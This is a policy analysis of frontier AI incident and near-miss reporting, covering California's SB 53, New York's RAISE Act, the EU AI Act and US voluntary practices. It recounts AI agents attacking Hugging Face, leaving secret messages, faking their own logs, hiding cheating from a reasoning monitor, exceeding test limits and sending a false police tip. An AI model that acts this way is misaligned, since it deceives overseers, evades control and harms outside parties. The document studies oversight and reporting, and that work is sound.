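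The guidance's most unusual advice concerns "training-safe recovery". Training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever it did to earn a reward. OpenAI found that during one training run, a model increasingly tried to look for hidden files or probe the limits of its tools, and that training then reinforced these attempts. Restarting such a run without correcting the rewards could strengthen the behaviour that caused the incident.

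Baker and colleagues also tried penalising a model whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention, so the monitor could no longer catch it. This is one of the clearest experimental examples of an AI safeguard making a danger worse. It counts against carelessly using a monitor's findings as a training signal, but not against monitoring itself.

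OpenAI's answer is to reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This is more promising than penalising suspicious reasoning, but it could teach models to declare difficult tasks broken. Under the guidance, developers should check that new controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying it. This is only a minimum test, because a control that passes could still miss a different kind of incident.

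### The missing count of harm prevented

None of these figures shows how much harm AI safeguards prevent. Anthropic's six harmful runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500, but that rate does not show how often a safeguard stopped Claude in the other runs. AISI's 10 out of 122 is about 8 percent, but Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns against reading it as a failure rate for commercial AI, because AISI had turned off some safeguards and allowed internet access.

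The number of requests that classifiers block would give only an upper limit on how often they prevent harm, because some blocked requests are harmless and others come from people who could find the same information elsewhere. The benefit of safety tests is even harder to measure, since it depends on what the developer does with the results.

The closest thing to a measurement is a test OpenAI ran after the July incident. It compared how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym with and without the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT. These safeguards could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. Like the air-bag comparison, the test isolates the effect of the protection, but OpenAI was judging its own safeguards, used only one evaluation, and measured attempts rather than harm.

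Outside researchers could run the same tasks with each safeguard on and off, in an environment isolated from real systems. They would need to count both the dangerous actions each safeguard stops and the harmless work it blocks. To estimate how much harm the safeguards prevent in ordinary use, they would also need to know how often agents attempt dangerous actions in that setting, which requires developers to record the attempts their safeguards stopped.

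## What must frontier AI developers report today?

In most cases, frontier AI developers must report an incident only if it seriously harmed someone or something. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on incident reporting, but the US Congress has not. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in to them. OpenAI notified the EU and told the public.

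### California's four kinds of reportable incident

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident". The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds:

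- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- harm results because a "catastrophic risk" has materialised;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

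A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

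Only the deception entry can apply when nobody has been harmed. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft itself until somebody was hurt. SB 53's separate whistleblower rules define this kind of incident more broadly than its reporting rules do, to include damage to property.

A developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the office needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can file reports too, but the office has to review only those from developers.

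The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but only from developers whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A smaller frontier developer has the same duty to report but faces no penalty under the act if it doesn't. Outside testers such as Irregular and Trajectory Labs have no duty under the act unless they train frontier models themselves. If an incident occurs in one of their tests, the company that made the model may still have to report it.

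SB 53 also requires large developers to send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months, whether or not an incident has occurred (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). An assessment could mention an escape from a test, but the law does not require the summary to list such events.

### Why the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold

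Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The agents' conduct matches two items in the definition of catastrophic risk, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the entries on weights, catastrophic harm and loss of control.

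The deception entry is harder to rule out. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined its conditions soon after the attack. They thought the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, but nobody outside the company yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The exemption for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking rather than deception. They thought the hardest condition to meet was that the incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The attack had cost little and injured nobody, so it was far from a disaster on the scale the law describes.

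Better evidence of deception came in late August, when outside investigators reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The last condition also concerns the risk that an incident demonstrates, not the damage it did, and hundreds of agents attacking an outside company together could be evidence of a greater risk. But almost any gain in a model's abilities adds some risk, and SB 53 does not define how large an increase is "material". Snow's conclusion is sound for the three entries that require harm, but debatable for deception, especially since the August findings.

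Arnold and Llerena also object that the rule is circular. A developer must report only after establishing that its model deceived it and that catastrophic risk has increased, although reports are meant to help find such things out. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair reason to leave out ordinary data breaches, but a weaker one for leaving out an attack by a developer's own model.

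Nobody outside the state government and the companies can easily check how the rule is working, because SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law and the office does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

### New York and Illinois copied the definition

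New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law, according to Arnold and Llerena, so an event that falls below the threshold in one state falls below it in all three.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was broader. It covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of model weights, and the critical failure of a developer's controls. It covered these events even if they hurt no one, as long as they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face attack would have been much more likely to qualify under that wording. Later amendments brought the law into line with California's.

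The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will report to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office said that developers would have to report within 72 hours of determining that an incident had occurred. New York will therefore hear of some incidents up to 12 days sooner than California, but neither state requires developers to report every event.

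### The European Union's "serious incident"

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". In a guide to the parallel rules for high-risk systems, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that an incident is serious if a malfunction leads directly or indirectly to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition excludes events that could have led to one of these outcomes but did not.

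The Act gives no number of days for these providers. The deadlines come from the Commission's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which regulators accept as a way to show compliance with the Act, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A company that has signed the Code should send a first report within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Unlike the Act, the Code lists cybersecurity breaches separately, so a breach has a deadline even if it is hard to say what property it harmed. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that there is no obvious deadline when a model misbehaves without concrete consequences.

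OpenAI, which has signed the whole Code, notified the Commission about the Hugging Face attack. EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reports that a spokesman confirmed this on 23 July, two days after the company's public disclosure. The wording of the rules helps explain why the attack led to a report to the EU but not to California. The EU's entry for property damage has no $1 billion minimum, and the Code covers a break-in whether or not the model deceived its developer. The notification does not prove that the law required it, since a company may report as a precaution.

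Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. One possible gap is that the duty applies only once a model is on the market. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the attack was an internal one it had never released. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been released, so the AI Office has a firmer basis in this case than it would if only unreleased models had been involved. The Code's commitments cover a model's whole life, but they bind only companies that choose to sign it.

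Two other OpenAI cases show that reporting depends heavily on how the company interprets "serious". ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) says that between 11 May and 2 July, 3,103 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki for software developers as a message board and made 14,666 edits. On 7 September a Commission spokesman confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but would not say when. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* later stated that the company had not reported the wiki case. The spokesman's confirmation is better evidence because he was answering questions about that case.

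The second case concerned RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers said in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had sent no formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the attempt to exploit a flaw. The Act does not clearly cover what happened under either account, although it was a near miss if the researchers are right.

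The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. In October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Lawyers disagree, however, about how far the Act reaches.

### Federal law and the October definitions

No US federal statute generally requires an AI developer to report dangerous behaviour by its models. CNA explained in September 2026 which older laws might apply. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal data has been exposed. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads customers about safety. A developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no duty to report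 it under these laws if no data leaked and no investor or customer was affected.

One bill in Congress would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Senators were also considering a proposal to let the commerce secretary ask companies for evidence that they were taking precautions. Neither was law when CNA reported on them.

The broadest federal definitions are in the voluntary practices that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published on 16 October. According to The National Law Review, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits on a task, or the operator's means of overseeing the agents. A control near-miss is an event that did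 not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Neither definition requires harm. An unauthorised payment or message to an outsider can count, so Claude's false homicide tip probably would.

The word "uninstructed" excludes cases in which someone deliberately caused the model's behavior. There is no control incident if a criminal tells a model to break into a bank, if an attacker hides commands in a web page that an agent reads, or if someone has deliberately trained a hidden trigger into the model. These exclusions separate misuse from cases where a model departs from its task, and the two need different remedies. But an operator often won't know at first whether an agent acted on its own or on a planted instruction, and the bank's losses are the same in either case.

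Some of Anthropic's test incidents would also be hard to classify. Claude had instructions to attack a fictional company, and it broke into a real one with the same name. An operator could describe that as following instructions or as exceeding an implicit limit. The definition covers implicit limits, which favours counting the break-in, but the agencies should have addressed mistaken targets directly.

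The practices advise developers to tell anyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that were not its final target. They also advise developers, after making any reports the law requires, to share information about control incidents and near misses with centres at NIST and the NSA, focusing on what the agent did without permission and why. This sharing is voluntary, but the National Law Review predicts that courts, insurers and business customers will treat the practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct, which would give companies a practical reason to follow them.

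SB 53 provides another way for a federal document to become binding. The emergency office may designate federal guidance whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's, and a developer may then choose to follow that guidance instead. A developer that makes this choice violates California law if it fails to meet the federal standard. Before designating a document that only asks developers to share information voluntarily, the office would have to decide whether such a request is strict enough.

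The table compares the main rules. Illinois is not listed separately because it uses California's definition.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Is harm required? | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | critical safety incident | yes, except for some deception by a model | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
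| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | same definition | same as California | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | serious incident | yes, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
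| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | usually | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | none of its own |
| US practices of October 2026 (voluntary) | control incident or control near-miss | no | no legal deadline | centres at NIST and the NSA | none |

### When the clock starts

Deadlines of 15 days or 72 hours are less strict than they sound, because when they start depends partly on the developer. In California, the clock starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, and in New York, when it determines that one has occurred. Under the EU Code, it starts when a company becomes aware that its model was involved. Under the rule for public companies, it starts only when the company decides that the incident is material.

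In the 2026 cases, much of the delay came before any of these points:

| Case | When it happened | When the developer realised | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | public on 21 July; Commission by 23 July |
| German wiki | 11 May to 2 July | unclear | Commission confirmed a report on 7 September |
| RubyGems | May | unclear | researchers published on 11 September |
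| Anthropic's test breaches | from April | after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July | public on 30 July |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own tests, according to KQED. If SB 53 had covered the attack, a report would have been due on 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI made that link and 24 days after the attack began. OpenAI told the public long before then. The earliest of Anthropic's breaches, which Anadolu Agency dates to April, had gone undisclosed for at least three months, but if the reporting period started at discovery, Anthropic would have been only days into it.

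A shorter deadline would only partly reduce delays like the one in the German wiki case, where almost four months passed between the first edits and the Commission's confirmation. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours would save at most 13 days, and the rest of the delay would depend on how soon the developer noticed what its agents were doing. A deadline that runs from discovery also gives companies that investigate slowly more time to report. Counting from the event would remove that advantage, but it would penalise companies for incidents they could not have known about.

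What triggers a reporting duty also affects when the deadline starts running. OpenAI staff noticed forbidden internet access and the agents' messages to each other in late May. Neither had hurt anyone, so the deadline under a harm-based rule would not have started. A duty to report such an event within 15 days of discovery would have produced a report around mid-June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

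### OpenAI's request and California's lawsuit

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that the law's reporting rules did not cover the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that summer. OpenAI had also opposed SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

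The change of position may be sincere, but it also suits the company. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that companies that disclose would face more scrutiny than those that say little, as long as reporting stayed voluntary. A company that has already published an embarrassing incident has less to lose from a rule that would require its competitors to publish theirs.

Newsom ordered state agencies in September to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). His expert panel's recommendations, released on 18 November, include wider incident reporting and a 48-hour deadline for critical incidents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading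 AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the state would be able to order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency. None of this is law yet, and legislators cannot introduce bills until they return on 7 December.

Two days before the recommendations appeared, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the lawsuit claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance. Bonta alleges that the company tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about their safety. The lawsuit is not based on a failure to report under SB 53.

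Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. At that rate, 400 violations would match SB 53's maximum penalty for one unreported incident, though courts can count a single misleading statement as many violations. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to how the company operates, which could matter more than the money. OpenAI replied that the case appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

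The complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own figures. The company had told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and Bonta now calls the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also says OpenAI failed to provide detailed information about dozens of the others, Lecher reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*.

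SB 53 gives developers none of the protection that pilots get when they report to NASA. It keeps incident reports out of the public record, but it does not stop the attorney general, who enforces the law, from using a report against the company that wrote it. Attorney General Bonta can reasonably answer that his case concerns reckless testing and misleading statements, and that aviation does not excuse recklessness either. Even so, what happened to OpenAI's figures may make company lawyers less willing to classify a borderline incident as "deceptive" and report it.

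## Where could a near-miss threshold for frontier AI be set?

Most laws on AI incidents require a report only after harm has occurred. Several researchers and companies want frontier AI developers to report near misses too, but they disagree about whether reporting should be mandatory, what should trigger a report and how much legal protection to offer in return.

### Voluntary or compulsory

In 2023 Kris Shrishak, of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, proposed copying aviation's voluntary, confidential and non-punitive reporting. Catalogues of AI incidents relied on news stories, so they recorded harm only after it had happened. Shrishak wanted companies that build or use AI to share how they had prevented serious incidents.

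The industry has since drafted something similar for AI security incidents. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited comments in August on a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The alliance behind it has more than 100 members, mostly technology companies, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Members would report incidents by set deadlines, such as 72 hours for telling customers, and the exchange would look for patterns and publish recommendations. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official who once reported his own mistake to NASA, objects that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA. The scheme is built around the participating organisations, and governments could only observe.

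The American rail regulator also copied NASA's aviation scheme and had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, doubt that AI developers would be easier to recruit. These developers compete hard, have been reluctant to share technical details of their models, and have almost no unions, whereas unions help run some of the airline programmes.

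*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, proposes making near-miss reports compulsory, including for events during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine serious cases. Developers would also have to preserve specified data, make agents easier to trace, and plan how to fix the failures. The brief suggests piloting safe harbours, legal protections for companies that report, to encourage candour.

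Others would make only some reports compulsory. Jeanmarie, a supporter of a federal database quoted by Bloomberg Government, suggests compulsory reporting for deaths, disrupted infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and voluntary reporting for near misses. Most industries do roughly this, but it suits AI less well. A near miss in the air often has several witnesses, including two crews and a controller, and any of them can report it. When an AI agent misbehaves inside a developer's network, perhaps a dozen employees know, and if their company stays silent, nobody else can report it. This is a reason to make reporting compulsory for at least some near misses.

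Wei and Heim studied nine industries, from dams to pesticides, and found seven choices that shape a reporting system:

- its purpose;
- who reports, and to whom;
- whether it covers safety, security or people's rights;
- how close to harm an event must have come;
- whether reporting is compulsory;
- whether reporters can stay anonymous;
- what happens after a report.

A reporting system's purpose constrains most of its other design choices. A system meant for learning needs people to report freely, but one meant to hold companies to account needs penalties, which discourage free reporting. Few systems achieve both purposes, so Wei and Heim suggest that a government wanting both may need two systems.

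They are less convincing about how much people would learn from near misses. The estimate they cite, that near misses in healthcare are up to 300 times as common as harm, has the same weakness as Heinrich's ratio.

### Writing the trigger in advance

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a threshold based on each developer's own claims about its model. Before releasing a model, the developer would write a "national security case", a document arguing from test results that the model poses no unacceptable danger. Any event that weakened a claim in the document would be an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

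A developer might claim, for example, that its model cannot help someone without hacking expertise to intercept communications at a power station. If it then found the model coaching a user through such an attack on an electricity substation, it would have to report this even if no power was lost. Ortega prefers this approach to the OECD's definition, which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. The staff on duty may not know what could plausibly cause serious harm at a water plant, but they can compare an event with a written claim.

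Ortega acknowledges that the scheme rewards developers for claiming as little as possible. The agency could review each document and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, but the staff on duty would then have to decide what is unacceptable, the kind of judgement the scheme was supposed to spare them. Narrow claims about safeguards would work better. "Agents in this test cannot reach the internet" is easy to check, and OpenAI's staff had evidence against such a claim in late May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Ortega's proposal covers only publicly released systems, so it would need extending to tests.

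Arnold and Llerena would set a broader threshold, with reports of anything unexpected, anything that reveals advanced abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, and any failure of safety or security measures. Reporting anything unexpected suits a technology whose dangers nobody has fully listed, but only the developer knows what it expected. Ortega's written claims could record those expectations.

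Any trigger also has to define what counts as one event. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) ask in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* whether a recurring failure should count once or many times, and where a near miss ends and an incident begins. The 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) evaluation could count as one near miss, ten or 19. A workable rule might require one report per test or training run, stating how many agents and actions were involved, and let the developer merge reports later if they turn out to share a cause.

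### Four events and three borrowed triggers

Aviation, nuclear power and the Veterans Affairs hospitals each offer a trigger that a regulator could adapt:

- **Listed events.** Report if an agent gains internet access it was not given, contacts an outsider without permission or makes an unauthorised payment.
- **Remaining protection.** Report if no more than one working safeguard stood between the event and serious harm.
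- **Potential severity.** Report if the event scores 3 on the Veterans Affairs grid. Here "catastrophic" means deaths or the escape of a dangerous model, and "major", which scores 3 only if frequent, includes a serious break-in at another organisation.

The table applies them to three events from 2026 and an invented one. In the invented event, an agent in a training run finds a password in a file and starts copying an unreleased model's weights to another machine on the developer's own network. A monitor stops it after a minute. To get the weights out of the company, the agent would still have had to get past a gateway that allows connections only to listed addresses and a separate limit on how much data can leave.

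No regulator has applied these triggers to AI, so their wording and all the verdicts are the author's own judgement.

| Event | Listed event? | One safeguard or none left? | Potential severity of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff notice agents exchanging messages and using forbidden internet access | yes | probably, if nobody was monitoring the agents | yes if the manager foresees frequent break-ins; no if it looks like harmless chatter |
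| During AISI's test, an agent tries to get malicious code into public software and a reviewer rejects it | yes | yes, only the reviewer | yes, if such attempts are frequent |
| Claude sends police a false homicide tip | yes | no, if detectives check tips before acting | no, the likely result is a wasted inquiry |
| Agent copies weights inside the developer's network (invented) | no | no, the gateway and the data limit remain | yes |
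| **What the reporter needs to know** | what the agent did | which safeguards were working, and whether they were independent | what could have happened next |

The list is the easiest to apply because an engineer can check it against a log. It misses the copied weights because its author considered only effects on the outside world. A better list would include them, since the October guidance tells operators to watch for ways an agent could copy weights, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

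Counting the remaining safeguards filters out events that were never close to serious harm, but it takes more investigation. If the gateway and the data limit turned out to run on the same faulty software, the invented event would become reportable. A developer might need weeks to discover that both safeguards depend on that software.

Under a threshold based on potential severity, the copied weights would count as a near miss immediately, but the score depends on how well the manager can imagine what might have happened. The OpenAI staff who handled the July outage did not understand the agents' messages, so they would probably have scored it too low.

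A regulator could therefore use the list for a quick first notice, because the list can be applied before anyone understands the event. The regulator could also add unauthorised copying of model weights to it. The follow-up report could state which safeguards remained, and potential severity could help decide which events deserve an independent investigation.

### Where the comparison with older industries fails

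The American nuclear regulator has a model of each plant and decades of data on pumps and generators, so it can estimate the probability that the remaining safeguards would fail. Nobody has an equivalent for AI agents. Suppose two safeguards remain and engineers know only that each fails between once in ten attempts and once in 1,000. Even if the two are independent, the chance that both fail could be anywhere from one in 100 to one in a million. That range is ten times as wide as the gap between the regulator's two cut-offs for precursors, so engineers could not use the calculation to distinguish a trivial event from a grave one.

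Unlike storm debris in a cooling system, an agent can also search for a weakness. The October guidance tells operators to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. If a safeguard fails once in 1,000 independent attempts, an agent that tries 1,000 times has about a 63 percent chance of getting through. An agent that learns from its failures may do better. A simple count of safeguards is less precise than a probability but doesn't require estimates of these numbers.

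AI developers have an advantage over older industries because they can rerun an event. An airline cannot repeat an approach with the same crew in the same tired state, but a developer that has kept the model and its test environment can come close to repeating the original conditions. The model may still behave differently, though. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a federal workshop found AI incidents hard to reproduce because systems can behave differently under similar conditions. If an agent breaks out in one run in 200, there is a 37 percent chance that 200 reruns will all look safe. Cutting that chance to 5 percent takes about 600 reruns.

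Even then, a clean result is reliable only if the model did not mislead its testers. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that there is no reliable scientific method for minimising the problem. Investigators therefore need original logs that the agent cannot alter, as well as reruns. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga advises organisations to rely on records made by the system an agent acts on, and to treat the agent's own account as a claim.

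### Too many reports

Automated agents can produce more near misses than people can review. Suppose a developer runs 10 million agent tasks a month and its monitors flag one in 1,000, which makes 10,000 alerts. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours, or about 16 people working full time. A rich developer can afford to hire that many reviewers, but a small state office receiving alerts from five developers can't.

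Arnold and Llerena suggest short first notices, with fuller reports later, and letting developers combine and anonymise less urgent reports. A tiered rule based on those ideas might require:

- a short notice within days if an agent affected an outsider, or if one safeguard or none remained;
- a quarterly summary of other listed events, grouped by cause;
- a preserved log of every remaining alert, open to auditors.

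Auditors could check the bottom tier by sampling. If they drew 300 of the 10,000 alerts at random and found that staff had wrongly dismissed three, they could estimate that staff had wrongly dismissed about 100 in total, with a plausible range of roughly 20 to 290. Sampling is a good way to test whether a developer classifies alerts honestly, but it would probably miss a single alert that warned of a disaster, because a sample of 300 has only a 3 percent chance of including any particular alert. People therefore still need to read every alert that monitors rate as severe.

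Software can also do some of the reporting, much as flight-data monitoring flags steep descents that pilots don't report. The October guidance suggests placing "canaries" to reveal agents that have exceeded their limits. A canary could be a fake password that no agent has a legitimate reason to use, so any use of it could generate a report automatically, without a manager first deciding whether it mattered.

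Automatic detection would still miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Anthropic did not notice Claude's false police tip for 72 days, according to TechRadar. Detailed logs also contain users' private information. MeriTalk reports that participants in the federal workshop raised this conflict between keeping evidence and protecting data. NIST plans to study logging and information sharing but has set no deadlines.

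### Lawsuits and safe harbours

Companies have good reason to fear that a candid report will help someone sue them. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72 percent of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Wei and Heim also warn that firms expecting lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records, which would undermine investigations as well as reporting.

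*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, proposes protecting developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they participate in good faith. A small deposit would not influence a company that could lose far more from an embarrassing disclosure.

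In a reply to Accascina on CircleID, Justin Philip Flores doubts that lawmakers would offer AI companies the immunity pilots get, especially after the summer's disclosures. He adds that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray without waiting for the pilot's report, which gives them leverage that a body relying on AI companies to volunteer evidence lacks.

A safe harbour that gives broad immunity could also harm the public by removing a deterrent to careless practices. Wei and Heim cite research which found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumers' complaints of identity theft by about 10 percent on average, possibly because the requirement made companies more careful.

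A narrower version would bar authorities from using a company's report as evidence against it if the report was prompt and honest. Authorities could still build a case from logs, witnesses and the victim's records, and victims could still sue. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate violations. California could still have sued OpenAI over reckless testing, but it could not have quoted a protected report in its complaint.

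The waiver also protects the livelihoods of individual pilots. An engineer at an AI company may fear her employer more than the state. She could report through a separate confidential channel to a body with no power to punish, and the regulator could use such reports to check what the company reports.

### Dangerous details and convenient definitions

A report on how an agent escaped could teach someone else how to make an agent escape. Wei and Heim note that sharing information about safety hazards is essential for learning, but that sharing security vulnerabilities is risky. The same event can involve both. A reporting body could keep the technical method confidential, warn organisations with the same weakness, and publish the general lesson once those organisations have fixed it.

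Companies might use that secrecy to hide embarrassing events. To address this, Accascina proposes keeping reports confidential but publishing their lessons by default, with narrow, documented and time-limited exceptions. The company involved could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but could not decide alone what stays secret.

Some companies will also look for gaps in the definition. When American states exempted encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, companies did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key, according to research cited by Wei and Heim. States that closed the loophole saw about 13 percent fewer consumer complaints about breaches. An AI developer could similarly give its agents such broad permissions that nothing they did would be unauthorised. A regulator could counter this by requiring developers to record an agent's permissions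 before each test and having auditors check whether the task needed them.

Ranking developers by their near-miss counts would favour those with the worst monitoring. Regulators could instead publish how quickly each developer finds planted violations and how many alerts its staff wrongly dismiss. Developers would find it harder to improve these figures by under-reporting.

### Reports from outside the frontier developers

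Even perfect reporting by a few large developers would leave out many dangerous agents. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available AI models running on local machines could power a worm (a program that spreads between computers) and adapt its strategy as it spread. When people run a model on their own hardware, its developer may never see what it does. By early 2026 there were also hundreds of thousands of tools for agents, many designed for finance and business.

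Matias and Zhang argue that the computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to how dangerous an agent is. They would consider how independently the agent acts, which tools it has and where it operates. A small model with access to a hospital's drug orders may deserve more attention than a frontier model that summarises meetings. They would also extend reporting to all the companies that supply and use the agent.

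The people an agent affects may also notice things its operator misses. TechRadar's writer estimates that about half of the roughly 30 events four large developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. OpenAI told Australia about a breach there 84 days after it happened. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) write in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* that no operational criteria yet exist for deciding when an AI incident needs international coordination, and they propose a common framework.

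Extending the full duty to every business that uses an agent would send the regulator too many complaints about bad software. A narrower rule would require businesses to report only when an agent seriously exceeded its permissions and affected someone outside the business, and would let anyone else report voluntarily. Companies that sell AI services should also collect complaints. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, consumers with product problems told the retailer or service provider 81 percent of the time and a government agency 10 percent of the time.

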